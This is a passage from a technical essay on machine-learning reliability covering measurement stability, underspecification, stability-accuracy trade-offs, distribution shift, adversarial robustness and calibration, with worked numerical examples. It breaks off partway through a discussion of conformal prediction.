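Algorithmic stability compares the outputs of training runs that differ slightly in their data, but admissible realisations can also differ in their sensors or starting points. In Fabiani's analysis of training, for example, both runs start from the same parameters, so the analysis does not cover disagreement between networks caused by different starting parameters.

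Žliobaitė extends the argument to distributionally robust optimisation. If several models have the same worst-case loss, the method gives no basis for choosing between them, and they may assign different values to the same observation. This can't happen when the problem has only one solution. Ridge regression on a fixed dataset and a fixed list of sensors has exactly one, so its predictions can change only if someone changes the data, the sensors or another setting.

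### Two thermometers on an Italian street

Her case study uses real sensor data. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Air Quality* (2016) page, a device with five metal oxide chemical sensors, placed at road level in a polluted part of an Italian city, produced 9,358 hourly records from March 2004 to February 2005. The sensors respond to gases other than their intended ones, and their behaviour drifts over time.

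Žliobaitė trained two linear regressions to infer air temperature from absolute and relative humidity and the readings of gas sensors. Model A used the sensors meant for carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides, and model B used those meant for non-methane hydrocarbons and nitrogen dioxide. She trained both on the first 60% of the records, skipped the next 20% to give the sensors time to drift, and tested on the last 20%. Her code first discards every record with a missing value, even one that neither model uses, so fewer than 9,358 records remained, and they may not cover the whole year.

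She then checked the models in three standard ways. She compared their mean squared errors on the training and test periods. To check calibration, she built prediction intervals with intended coverage from 10% to 90% and counted how often they contained the true temperature. To test robustness, she added random noise to the standardised inputs, increasing its standard deviation from 0 to 1. She reports the results as graphs, without printing the errors or the size of the disagreement. She judged from the graphs that the two models had comparable errors, similar calibration and a similar loss of accuracy as the noise grew. But the difference between their readings changed in size and direction with the true temperature, which random noise would not explain.

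She concludes that neither model's output counts as a measurement of temperature. On her account, a failure of stability means that the measurement is not well defined, so it doesn't show that only one of the models is valid.

That seems too strong for this example, because the dataset includes the true temperature. The difference between the two readings equals the difference between the two models' errors, so wherever the models disagree, at least one is wrong by an amount we can calculate. A graph of each model's error against temperature would have shown the problem without comparing the models. The standard checks missed it because they average over temperatures.

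The choice of inputs also makes the example unusual. Absolute humidity is the amount of water vapour in the air, and relative humidity is that amount as a share of the most the air could hold at its temperature. Together they determine the temperature, but the relation is curved, so a linear regression can only approximate it. The two models probably use their different gas sensors to correct for the curve in different ways. If so, they disagree because a linear model is too simple for the task, and their disagreement does not cast doubt on what "temperature" means.

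The argument is stronger when there is no independent measurement to check the models against. Suppose two models estimate patients' pain from video of their faces, and both learned from nurses' ratings. If they match the ratings equally well but disagree about patients who cannot speak, there is no direct measurement of pain to show which is right. Žliobaitė expects the risk to be greatest for quantities that are latent or abstract. She doesn't object to using unstable models for prediction or ranking, as long as people treat the outputs as predictive proxies.

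### Fifty networks with the same accuracy

The case study compares two sets of sensors, but earlier evidence shows that models can diverge even when the data, inputs and design are the same. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) call a pipeline underspecified if it can return many distinct predictors that do equally well on held-out test data. They distinguish this from a structural mismatch between training and use. For example, if every husky in the training photographs stood on snow, any model that fits them well might learn to look for snow. In an underspecified pipeline, some models might rely on the snow and others on the animal, even though they all score equally well on the usual test.

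In an experiment reported in their paper and its 2020 preprint, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers of a standard design, ResNet-50, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The networks differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the chance elements of training, such as the starting parameters. Their average accuracy on ordinary ImageNet test images was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. The researchers then ran stress tests, which check a model under conditions that the usual test leaves out. On pixelated images, average accuracy was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the accuracies were normally distributed, the best and worst of 50 networks would typically be about half a point apart on the ordinary images and 11 points apart on the pixelated ones.

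The ordinary test did not reveal that these 50 networks differed on pixelated images. The choice among them for such images may not matter much, because a network that is right about a fifth of the time is too inaccurate to use. But the test also did not reveal differences on the ordinary images themselves, where two networks gave different labels to 16.0% of the photographs on average. On ObjectNet, a collection that shows everyday objects in unusual positions and surroundings, they disagreed on 50.9%.

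D'Amour and colleagues also found evidence of underspecification in medical imaging, language processing, clinical risk prediction and genomics. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) reviews similar stress tests that researchers have since run in several of these fields. It also describes a method by Hinns and colleagues, who detect underspecification by comparing the explanations of models from one pipeline to see whether they rely on different features. The paper itself proposes building clinicians' experience into the model, so that training favours some of the equally accurate models over others, and tries this on prostate cancer.

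Underspecification also makes it harder to show that one model is better than another. Christodoulou and colleagues estimated that 86% of medical-imaging papers on classification, and 53% of those on segmentation (outlining structures in an image), had more than a 5% chance of falsely claiming superiority. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds a term for the variation between seeds, which this estimate left out.

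Such a term can matter a lot. Suppose two models are each about 80% accurate on separate test sets of 1,000 cases. If we count only sampling error, their accuracies must differ by about 3.5 points to be significantly different at the 5% level. If accuracy also varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, the gap must be about 4.5 points before we can attribute it to the models' designs. With 100,000 cases each, the required gap is only 0.35 points for sampling error alone, but about 2.8 points when variation between seeds is included. More test cases can't remove that variation, but training each design with several seeds would reduce it.

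### The same relation with different slots

Freiesleben and Grote have a good reply to this, because their definition of robustness allows the target to be the measured value and the modifier to be the training run. The domain is then the set of admissible realisations, and the tolerance is the largest acceptable difference between readings. Their formula compares each reading with a baseline, whereas Žliobaitė compares every pair. But, as with accuracy at the hospitals, readings that are all close to the baseline must also be close to one another. The change of quantifier can therefore be expressed by filling these four slots differently. D'Amour and colleagues themselves present their experiments as a check on stability in Yu's sense, with the seed varied.

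The idea also has precedents. Philosophers of science who ask whether a result holds across many models vary the model and keep the subject fixed. Cronbach and colleagues did much the same with raters. In their terms, a device that always reads 2 degrees too high is like a strict or lenient rater, and disagreement that changes with the temperature is like a rater's preference for some people's work. Their coefficient for devices A and B is about 0.97, because a disagreement of 2 degrees is small beside a range of 20. That would reassure someone who only wants to know which day was hottest, but not someone who wants to know when the warming was faster.

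So Žliobaitė has not found a property that the shared definition leaves out, but her point about evidence still holds. An auditor's finding that one network keeps its accuracy on pixelated images doesn't transfer to the next network from the same pipeline, even though both claims have a target, a modifier, a domain and a tolerance. As she says, no test of a single trained model can establish measurement stability. Establishing it requires testing several admissible models, and people may disagree about which are admissible. A developer could even make a measurement look stable by declaring device B inadmissible after seeing its readings.

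Žliobaitė goes further and calls measurement stability "orthogonal" to the standard criteria, on the grounds that the properties vary independently. This is not quite true of accuracy, because high accuracy guarantees some agreement on data like those used to measure it. If two classifiers give an image different labels, at least one is wrong, so their rate of disagreement can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Two networks that are each wrong on 24.1% of ImageNet images can disagree on at most 48.2%. Similarly, if two thermometers each have a root-mean-square error of 1 degree, their root-mean-square disagreement on the same data is at most 2 degrees, a limit that devices A and B reach.

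The same inequality gives a minimum error rate from disagreement alone, without the correct labels. Pairs of networks disagreed on an average of 50.9% of the ObjectNet images, so their average error rate there must have been at least 25%. Disagreement and error can be more closely related than this minimum suggests. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a finding by Jiang and colleagues that disagreement across training runs predicts test error.

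Agreement is much weaker evidence of accuracy, because models can make the same mistakes. The ImageNet networks were wrong more often than they disagreed, and thermometers that always read 20 degrees would agree perfectly. Žliobaitė therefore recommends choosing the more stable procedure only among those with comparable accuracy, even if it is slightly less accurate. These connections between accuracy and agreement come from the arithmetic of errors, not from the four slots.

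## Whether accuracy, stability and robustness rise together

Žliobaitė's advice to give up a little accuracy for a more stable procedure assumes that stability has a price. Sometimes it improves accuracy instead. Suppose we again estimate a probability of 0.7 from 20 outcomes, but move the sample mean $\bar{x}$ part of the way towards 0.5 by reporting

$$0.5 + c\,(\bar{x} - 0.5),$$

with $c$ between 0 and 1. Replacing one outcome now changes the estimate by $0.05c$. The estimate varies less than the sample mean but is biased, and its mean squared error is $0.0105c^2 + 0.04(1-c)^2$.

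| $c$ | Largest change when one outcome is replaced | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (sample mean) | 0.05 | 0.0105 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.0083 |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.0126 |
| 0 (always 0.5) | 0 | 0.04 |

As $c$ falls from 1 to about 0.8, the estimate becomes both more stable and more accurate. As $c$ falls further, the estimate becomes more stable but less accurate, and below about 0.58 it is less accurate than the sample mean. The best $c$ depends on the true probability, which we don't know. If that probability were 0.95, using $c = 0.8$ would quadruple the error, from 0.0024 to 0.0096.

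### What stability costs in estimation

Because the true distribution is unknown, statisticians often judge a method by its largest expected error over a class of distributions. The minimax risk is the lowest such error that any method can achieve. In *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation*, Chakraborty, Luo and Barber (2026) work out how much this risk rises when the method must also be stable.

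They use two definitions of stability. In the worst-case version, replacing any one observation in any dataset moves the estimate by at most $\beta$. In the average-case version, we take any $n+1$ observations and make two datasets, each by deleting one observation at random. The two estimates must differ by at most $\beta$ on average. For the mean of 20 yes-or-no outcomes, the smallest possible $\beta$ is 0.05 in the worst case and about 0.025 on average, because two outcomes chosen at random differ no more than about half the time.

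For observations between 0 and 1, Chakraborty and colleagues find the exact minimax risk under worst-case stability. Rescaled to this range, it is the larger of

$$\frac{(1-n\beta)^2}{4} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{4(\sqrt{n}+1)^2},$$

where the first term counts as zero if $\beta$ exceeds $1/n$.

The first term comes from comparing a dataset of 20 zeros with one of 20 ones. Twenty replacements turn one into the other, so the two estimates differ by at most $20\beta$, which is 0.5 when $\beta = 0.025$. If the true probability is 0 in one case and 1 in the other, the correct answers differ by 1, so at least one estimate must be wrong by 0.25 or more. Its squared error is then at least 0.0625.

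The second term is the risk with no stability requirement. For 20 observations it is 0.0083, which the method above achieves with $c$ of about 0.82. For yes-or-no outcomes, the error of this method is the same whatever the true probability. Its sensitivity is 0.041, so someone who wanted only to minimise the largest error would still choose an estimate more stable than the sample mean.

With more data, we can gain almost no stability without losing accuracy. For 10,000 observations, the best $c$ is 0.99. If we require half the sensitivity of the sample mean, the minimax risk stays at 0.0625, about 2,500 times what it would be without that requirement. Chakraborty and colleagues call this a sharp transition, meaning that, ignoring logarithmic factors, a $\beta$ well above some threshold doesn't slow the rate at which error falls, while with a $\beta$ well below it, no estimator does much better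 than one that always gives the same answer. They call any other pattern gradual.

For bounded data, the thresholds for worst-case and average-case stability are within a factor of two of each other. If the allowed $\beta$ is below the relevant threshold by a factor of $1+\delta$, the error with plentiful data is of order $\delta^2$ under the worst-case requirement and $\delta^3$ under the average-case one. For $\delta = 0.1$, these are 0.01 and 0.001, up to constants. The average-case error is smaller because the sample mean can be shrunk less when it is close to 0 or 1, since nearly all the outcomes are then the same and random deletions seldom matter.

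The difference is much larger for data with no upper limit, where one value can move the sample mean by any amount. Suppose we know only that the average squared value is at most $r^2$. A worst-case stable method has to discard extreme observations, and the best achievable error is of order

$$\frac{r^4}{(n\beta)^2} + \frac{r^2}{n},$$

or $r^2$ if that is smaller. To keep the usual rate of $r^2/n$, we need $\beta$ to be about $r/\sqrt{n}$. With 10,000 observations and $r = 1$, this is 0.01, a hundred times the level that bounded data would allow. If the $k$th moment is bounded instead, for some $k$ above 2, the first term becomes $r^{2k}/(n\beta)^{2(k-1)}$, so worst-case stability is cheaper when extreme values are rarer.

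Average-case stability with $\beta$ of order $r/n$ still allows the usual rate for these heavy-tailed data. A random deletion rarely removes the most extreme observation, and its average effect depends on the average size of the observations. The method of Chakraborty and colleagues can therefore keep the ordinary mean and scale it down only when the average absolute value exceeds $2r$.

Estimating a smooth curve at a single point gives a similar result. Only nearby observations are informative, so each has a large effect on the estimate and the rest have almost none. If $\nu$ measures the curve's smoothness, the best method with worst-case stability $\beta$ has an error of order $(n\beta)^{-2\nu} + n^{-2\nu/(2\nu+1)}$, up to a constant limit. With $\nu = 1$ and a million observations, the usual error of about 0.0001 requires a worst-case $\beta$ of about 0.0001, but can be reached with an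 average-case $\beta$ of about 0.000001.

Chakraborty and colleagues' fourth problem is to estimate $d$ means when at most $s$ of them are not zero. A standard method, soft thresholding, moves every sample mean towards zero by a fixed amount and stops at zero. One observation can change many coordinates, so the method's sensitivity grows with $\sqrt{d}$. They instead move every sample mean by the $(s+1)$th largest absolute sample mean. If the sample means are 9, 7, 3 and 1 and $s = 2$, the estimates are 6, 4, 0 and 0. The sensitivity then depends on $s$, not $d$. With 10,000 means, four of them non-zero, the guarantee is about 18 times as tight.

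The table gives the error rate without a stability requirement and the smallest $\beta$ that still allows it, apart from constants and logarithmic factors.

| What to estimate | Usual error | Worst-case $\beta$ | Average-case $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of bounded data | $r^2/n$ | $r/n$ | $r/n$ |
| Mean of heavy-tailed data with bounded second moment | $r^2/n$ | $r/\sqrt{n}$ | $r/n$ |
| $d$ bounded means, $s$ of them non-zero | $r^2 s\log(d)/n$ | $r\sqrt{s}/n$ | $r\sqrt{s}/n$ |
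| Smooth curve at a point | $n^{-2\nu/(2\nu+1)}$ | $n^{-2\nu/(2\nu+1)}$ | $1/n$ |

These results support Yu's decision to require predictability as well as stability, since past a certain point more stability makes estimates worse. They also suggest that analysts should usually ask for average-case stability, which reduces accuracy far less in two of the four problems.

However, these trade-offs apply only to the best achievable methods. An actual method may be far from the best, and then its accuracy and stability can improve together. For example, switching from the last-outcome rule to the sample mean improves both accuracy and worst-case stability.

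*Stable Algorithms Lower Bounds for Estimation* (2026) identifies problems in which stable algorithms, as the paper defines them, must fail but fast unstable ones succeed. One such problem is recovering a hidden shortest path, which Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard route-finding method, can do. Stability might be a handicap here because a small change in the length of one road can make a completely different route the shortest.

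### Sparse models and duplicate features

The lasso, which Yu used on the voxels, is called sparse because it sets most coefficients to zero. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012) prove in *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* that a sparse algorithm cannot have worst-case stability. The proof for the lasso, in *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008), relies on duplicate features.

Suppose a clinic predicts the severity of an illness from how far a patient's temperature is above normal, measured with two thermometers. The thermometers agree for every patient but the last, whose severity is 0. For that patient, the first reads 0 and the second reads 3. The lasso puts a weight of, say, 2 on the first thermometer and none on the second, so it correctly predicts 0 for the last patient.

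If we delete that patient, the two thermometers are identical in the remaining data, so a weight of 2 on the second one fits equally well and has the same penalty. If the lasso picks that solution, the prediction for the deleted patient jumps from 0 to 6. Collecting more patients whose readings agree doesn't help, because the tie remains. A rule that always picks the first thermometer doesn't help either, since we can swap the last patient's two readings. Ridge regression isn't sparse, but it avoids the problem by splitting the weight between the thermometers, and the effect of one patient then shrinks as the data grow.

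The theorem is about worst cases, and the patient in this example is unusual. If the two thermometers also agreed on new patients, the prediction would be the same whichever one the lasso picked, and only the interpretation would change, as it did for the voxels. The theorem probably doesn't apply to the sparse means of Chakraborty and colleagues, because each coordinate is a separate quantity that no duplicate can replace.

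*Robust Regression and Lasso* also proves that the lasso is robust to disturbed features. When the loss is the overall size of the errors, the lasso's solution has the smallest worst-case loss if each feature's column of values can change by up to a fixed amount. The lasso still cannot withstand the removal of a single patient. The paper uses the robustness to disturbed features to prove that, with a suitably weakening penalty, the lasso's error approaches that of the best linear predictor as the data grow. An algorithm can therefore learn successfully without worst-case stability, which fits the earlier finding that the expected generalisation gap depends on average stability, a much weaker condition.

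*Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) proposes reporting several small models and stating which features can substitute for one another. For people who want to interpret the selected features, this keeps the models sparse and reduces the instability. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are near-duplicates, as are $X_3$ and $X_4$, the analyst would report all four pairs that take one feature from each group. A switch from one thermometer to the other would then no longer look like a new finding.

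### Accuracy before and after a shift

The results so far concern learning algorithms. For fitted models, the evidence comes mostly from experiments that compare many models on the same tests.

To study distribution shift, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models for *Accuracy on the Line*, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They measured each model's accuracy on new data from the training distribution and on data from a different distribution, then plotted the two against each other on a probit scale, which stretches out accuracies near 0 and 1.

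The points often lay close to a straight line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and tested on a newly gathered version of it, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation in accuracy after the shift. For 162 models of satellite images tested on later years, the figure was 98.4%. Training a model for longer, giving it more data or changing its settings moved its point along the line but not off it.

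Such a line makes accuracy on familiar data a useful predictor of accuracy after the shift. Suppose the line has a slope of 1 and lowers every accuracy by 0.5 on the probit scale. A model with 90% accuracy on familiar data would then have 78% after the shift, and one with 95% would have 87%, so the more accurate model would lose less. But a model with only 20% accuracy would fall to 9%, losing 11 points where the 90% model loses 12. By Freiesleben and Grote's definition, if distance is the absolute change in accuracy, the 20% model would count as slightly more robust than the 90% model. Whether robustness rises with accuracy can therefore depend on how we measure the loss, even when accuracy after the shift always rises with accuracy on familiar data.

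There are important exceptions. Miller and colleagues also trained models to find tumours in tissue samples from several hospitals, then tested them on samples from a hospital that supplied no training data. Among models that were 95% accurate on familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs did not remove this spread, so the variation between random seeds that D'Amour and colleagues studied does not fully explain it. Strong data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the images to the training data, reduced but did not eliminate the spread.

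Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that the models that do best on familiar data may even do worst after a shift if the training data are noisy and contain nuisance features. They prove a lower bound on the error of linear classifiers after a shift under these conditions. The same reversal can happen without noisy labels. The rule that relied most on Bühlmann's symptom score was the best in familiar clinics and the worst under strong shifts.

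More recent work confirms that the relation is usually positive but depends on what is measured. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) tested 326 publicly available image classifiers. More accurate models tended to keep a larger share of their ordinary accuracy on images such as sketches and silhouettes, which was the paper's measure of robustness to a new domain. But *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), a study of 56 networks of one design, found no steady relation between accuracy and the ability to detect unfamiliar inputs. Detection improved with accuracy among the less accurate networks, but the trend did not continue among the more accurate ones, and it varied with the detection method. Detecting unfamiliar images is a different ability from classifying them correctly, and a hospital might need a model that does both.

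The evidence gives some support for relating generalisation to robustness to shift, since a developer who knows nothing else should usually expect the more accurate model to do better elsewhere. It doesn't support skipping the test at the new hospital, because the tumour models are the closest case here to the pneumonia model, and their accuracy on familiar data predicted almost nothing about their performance elsewhere.

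### Accuracy under attack

Researchers have disagreed more sharply about adversarial robustness, which is robustness to deliberate attacks. According to Hesse and colleagues, Tsipras and colleagues suggested in 2019 that it conflicts with accuracy, but Yang and colleagues found in 2020 that a model can have both.

Accuracy and robustness can conflict, as a simple example shows. Suppose a classifier can tell cats from dogs by ear shape, which is right 90% of the time, or by fur texture, which is right 99% of the time. An attacker can reverse the texture signal without any visible change but can't alter the ears. A classifier that uses texture is then 99% accurate normally and 1% accurate under attack, while one that uses ear shape is 90% accurate in both cases. When the two signals disagree, the classifier has to follow one of them, so no classifier can have 99% accuracy normally and 90% under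 attack.

But on some tasks a classifier can be both accurate and robust. If the attacker can never move an image as far as halfway to the nearest possible image of the other animal, a classifier that gives each image the label of the nearest possible unaltered image is always right, whether or not the image has been attacked. Any conflict between accuracy and robustness on such a task must come from the training method, the model or a shortage of data.

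Hesse and colleagues found evidence that seems to support both sides. Across all 326 models, accuracy and adversarial robustness rose together. But accuracy was 0.82 for 11 ordinary models and 0.74 for versions that had undergone adversarial training, which uses deliberately misleading images as training examples. The table gives this and four other comparisons. Each robustness score is a share of the model's ordinary accuracy, and not every difference is statistically significant.

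| Change in training | Models compared | Accuracy | Adversarial robustness | Robustness to corruption | Robustness to a new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 11 | 0.82 → 0.74 | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.66 → 0.62 | 0.60 → 0.63 |
| Larger labelled dataset (transformers) | 16 | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.61 → 0.69 |
| Self-supervised training, then fine-tuning | 25 | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.58 → 0.73 |
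| Long training with a modern recipe (A1) | 19 | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.12 → 0.47 | 0.50 → 0.06 | 0.52 → 0.31 |
| Training on images with text | 24 | 0.81 → 0.74 | 0.18 → 0.10 | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.56 → 1.00 |

The two findings about adversarial robustness are compatible. The 326 models differ in their data, design and training, and a better recipe can improve both properties. Self-supervised training, which learns from unlabelled images first, did so. Adversarial training instead changes the goal of training, and it improved accuracy under attack but reduced ordinary accuracy. Multiplying the average scores suggests that accuracy under attack rose from roughly 10% to 38%, while ordinary accuracy fell by 8 points. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how likely attacks are.

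Different kinds of robustness also moved in opposite directions. The A1 recipe left accuracy almost unchanged and nearly quadrupled adversarial robustness, but it almost eliminated robustness to blur, noise and other corruptions. Training on images with text lowered adversarial robustness and greatly improved performance in new domains. Across all the models, Hesse and colleagues found no significant correlation between adversarial robustness and robustness to either corruptions or new domains. As with the robots, a score for one kind of robustness was a poor predictor of another, which supports Freiesleben and Grote's insistence on naming the modifier.

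### Experiments that could settle more

Published models differ in too many ways for correlations across them to show whether accuracy and adversarial robustness must conflict. A more informative experiment would keep the network's design fixed and vary both the strength of adversarial training and the amount of data, say from 10,000 images to 10 million. If the accuracy lost to adversarial training shrinks towards zero as the data grow, the conflict was due to a shortage of data. If it levels off above zero, the cause is either the training method or the task itself. Repeating the experiment on artificial images whose classes are known to be far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust would help separate these two explanations.

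For distribution shift, one could start with a task on which the models follow a line, then gradually add wrong labels and nuisance features. If Sanyal and colleagues are right, the line's slope will flatten and eventually turn negative. If cleaning the labels of the tumour images also brought the scattered models closer to a line, label noise would be a likely cause of the scatter.

The least tested relation is the one between algorithmic stability and robustness to a new hospital. The nine qualities that Hesse and colleagues measured do not include how much a model changes when its developers retrain it on slightly different data. To test this relation, researchers could take 20 training procedures, retrain each on 50 slightly altered datasets, and record the stability of the predictions along with accuracy at the home hospital and several others. They could also bag some of the procedures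 to raise stability deliberately. Without bagging, the experiment would take 1,000 training runs, fewer than Miller and colleagues carried out, but bagging would multiply that number.

The important comparison would be between procedures that are equally accurate at the original hospital. If the more stable ones did better at the other hospitals, developers would have a reason to use stability as evidence of robustness to shift. The stability theorems give little reason to expect this, because they don't cover new hospitals.

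## Why calibration and uncertainty quantification are usually kept separate

A doctor who reads a diagnosis from the pneumonia model may also want to know how likely it is to be wrong. Many researchers treat this question as separate from whether the diagnosis would change if the developers altered the training data. Their reasons do not all establish the same thing, and some hold only while nobody retrains the model.

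### Forecasts and outcomes

The simplest reason is that calibration compares outputs with what happened, while stability compares outputs with one another. We need to know how often the event occurred to check whether forecasts of 70% are calibrated. We can check whether a forecast is stable without knowing the outcomes for new cases, by retraining the model on slightly different data and seeing whether the forecast changes.

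Calibration comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) reproduces a table that Hallenbeck published in 1920. The table sorts 123 rain forecasts into ten probability ranges and shows how often it rained in each range. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Brier made a similar table from 85 forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. When the forecast probability of rain was at least 80%, it rained only half the time, and Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust the scale.

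He also proposed a score that forecasters cannot expect to improve by misstating their opinion. In its modern form, the Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for rain and 0 for no rain, so lower scores are better. (The original score is twice as large because it counts rain and no rain separately.) Someone who believes that rain has a probability of 0.7 expects a score of 0.21 from forecasting 0.7, but 0.30 from forecasting certain rain.

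The meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three terms in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Let $f$ be the forecast, $\pi$ the frequency of the event on occasions with that forecast, and $\bar p$ its overall frequency. The score is then

$$\underbrace{\bar p(1-\bar p)}_{\text{uncertainty}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\pi-\bar p)^2\big]}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(f-\pi)^2\big]}_{\text{reliability}}.$$

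Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate occasions when the event is likely from occasions when it is not. In this tradition, "reliability" has yet another meaning, calibration, and the reliability term is zero when the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended the formula to events with more than two possible outcomes and to every score that rewards honest forecasts. None of the three terms compares two versions of the forecaster.

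This may be partly because the early forecasters were people. An office can archive a person's forecasts, but it can't retrain that person without one day's weather data. Robust statisticians and learning theorists studied estimators and algorithms, and could change the data these were given.

Checking that forecasts are consistent with one another does not replace checking them against outcomes. A forecaster is coherent if their probabilities obey the laws of probability, so that no combination of bets at their own odds is certain to lose them money. Dawid (1982) proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that coherent forecasters who learn each day's weather before making the next forecast must be certain that they will be well calibrated in the long run. They must stay certain however badly their past forecasts have matched the weather. Yet real forecasters are rarely perfectly calibrated,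 as Dawid notes, and the only way to detect their miscalibration is to compare their forecasts with the actual weather.

This is a good reason to define calibration and stability separately, but one may still affect the other. The generalisation gap also depends on outcomes, yet stability limits it.

### Two calibrated models that disagree

Calibrated models can disagree with each other, so a calibration test is not a test of stability. Suppose half of all patients have symptom A and, independently, half have symptom B. The probability of an infection is 0.9 with both symptoms, 0.5 with one and 0.1 with neither. One model uses only symptom A and another uses only symptom B. If each predicts the infection rate given its symptom, both are calibrated, but for a patient with only symptom A, the first predicts 0.7 and the second predicts 0.3.

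| Symptoms | Share of patients | True probability | Model using A | Model using B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 25% | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only A | 25% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Only B | 25% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Neither | 25% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Half the patients with symptom A also have symptom B, so the infection rate among all patients with symptom A is the average of 0.9 and 0.5, or 0.7. This matches the first model's forecast for them. The same reasoning applies to its forecast of 0.3 and to the second model, so both models are perfectly calibrated. Bröcker proves in general that the true probability of an event given any piece of information is a calibrated forecast. Both models have an uncertainty of 0.25, a resolution of 0.04 and a reliability term of 0, so both have a Brier score of 0.21, even though they give different forecasts for half of all patients.

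A learning algorithm that picks whichever symptom predicts better in its training data could return either model. With plenty of data, the model it returns would nearly always be well calibrated. But because the symptoms are equally informative, the choice will sometimes depend on a single patient, and replacing that patient could change a forecast from 0.7 to 0.3.

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) replies that nobody has to accept such a disagreement. Among patients with only symptom A, one model forecasts a 0.7 probability of infection and the other 0.3, so at least one must be wrong about the infection rate in that group. In this example both are wrong, because the rate is 0.5.

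Their procedure finds the cases on which the two models' forecasts differ by more than a chosen amount $\varepsilon$. It splits them into two groups by which model's forecast is higher, and measures how often the event occurs in each group. It then picks the model and group for which a correction would improve the forecasts most, and shifts that model's forecasts for the group by their average error. This lowers the model's Brier score by the group's share of cases times the square of that error, here $0.25 \times 0.2^2 = 0.01$. The procedure repeats these steps until the models differ by more than $\varepsilon$ on less than a chosen share $\alpha$ of cases.

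If $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha$ are both 0.1, four corrections are enough here, although the general bound allows 6,720. Both models then forecast 0.7 for patients with both symptoms, 0.5 for those with one and 0.3 for those with neither, and their Brier scores fall to 0.19. But the models are no longer calibrated, because 90% of the patients with a forecast of 0.7 have the infection. Roth and colleagues say clearly that they guarantee only that the models will agree, not that the forecasts will be true.

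Averaging the two original models gives exactly the same forecasts. So if the developers bagged the unstable algorithm and about half the bags favoured each symptom, the result would be more stable and more accurate than either model, but less well calibrated. Perhaps the best argument for measuring calibration separately is that improving stability can make calibration worse.

The damage is easy to repair. The forecasting researchers Zhu and Ebert point out that one can always correct reliability statistically, but not resolution. Replacing the reconciled models' forecasts of 0.7 with 0.9 and 0.3 with 0.1 gives the true probabilities and a Brier score of 0.17. Relabelling the original models' forecasts would achieve nothing, because each model was already calibrated and lacked information about the other symptom.

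Reconciliation needs data that neither model was trained on, but the amount does not depend on how complex the models are. It may also produce a different kind of model from the original ones, as here, where both final models use both symptoms. Roth and colleagues say this is why their result is consistent with earlier findings, such as those of D'Amour and colleagues, of equally accurate models that disagree. Those findings came from searching within a fixed class of models. For the few people about whom the final models still disagree, Roth and colleagues suggest asking a panel of experts. Du and colleagues have extended the method so that the models also agree on the best action for each person, according to *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025).

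The reply also shows that ordinary calibration is a weak requirement. Feinberg and Stewart proposed a stricter one, cross-calibration, which compares forecasts with outcomes separately for each combination of the two models' forecasts. Both original models fail it, because the infection rate is 0.5 when one forecasts 0.7 and the other 0.3. Two models that both pass can't disagree substantially about many people, since a single infection rate can't match two different forecasts.

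Calibration that is strict enough therefore forces models to agree. But we can't demand it for every possible group of patients, because most groups are too small to measure their infection rates. Roth and colleagues note that models can be calibrated on a large collection of groups and still differ. Dawid proved in 1985 that forecasters must eventually agree if they are calibrated on every selection of cases a computer could pick out, but they may still disagree on any finite set of data.

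### Coverage from ranks

Prediction intervals can have guaranteed coverage even when the algorithm behind them is highly unstable. The standard method is split conformal prediction. Developers train a model on one part of their data, apply it to the rest, called the calibration data, and score each calibration case, for example by the size of the model's error.

Suppose a model predicts how many days patients will stay in hospital. The developers have 19 calibration patients and want their intervals to contain the true value 90% of the time. They sort the 19 errors and take the 18th smallest. If that error is 3 days and the model predicts a stay of 7 days for a new patient, the interval runs from 4 to 10 days.

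The proof is a counting argument. If the 19 calibration patients and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order, their 20 errors are exchangeable too, because the same fitted model produced all of them. The new patient has "no special status amongst the calibration data", as *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) puts it. If no two errors are equal, the new patient's error is therefore equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats this property as central to the method. The interval contains the true value exactly when the new error is among the 18 smallest, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%. Ties can only raise this probability.

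With $n$ calibration scores and a permitted error rate of $\alpha$, the general rule in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) is to take the score with rank

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

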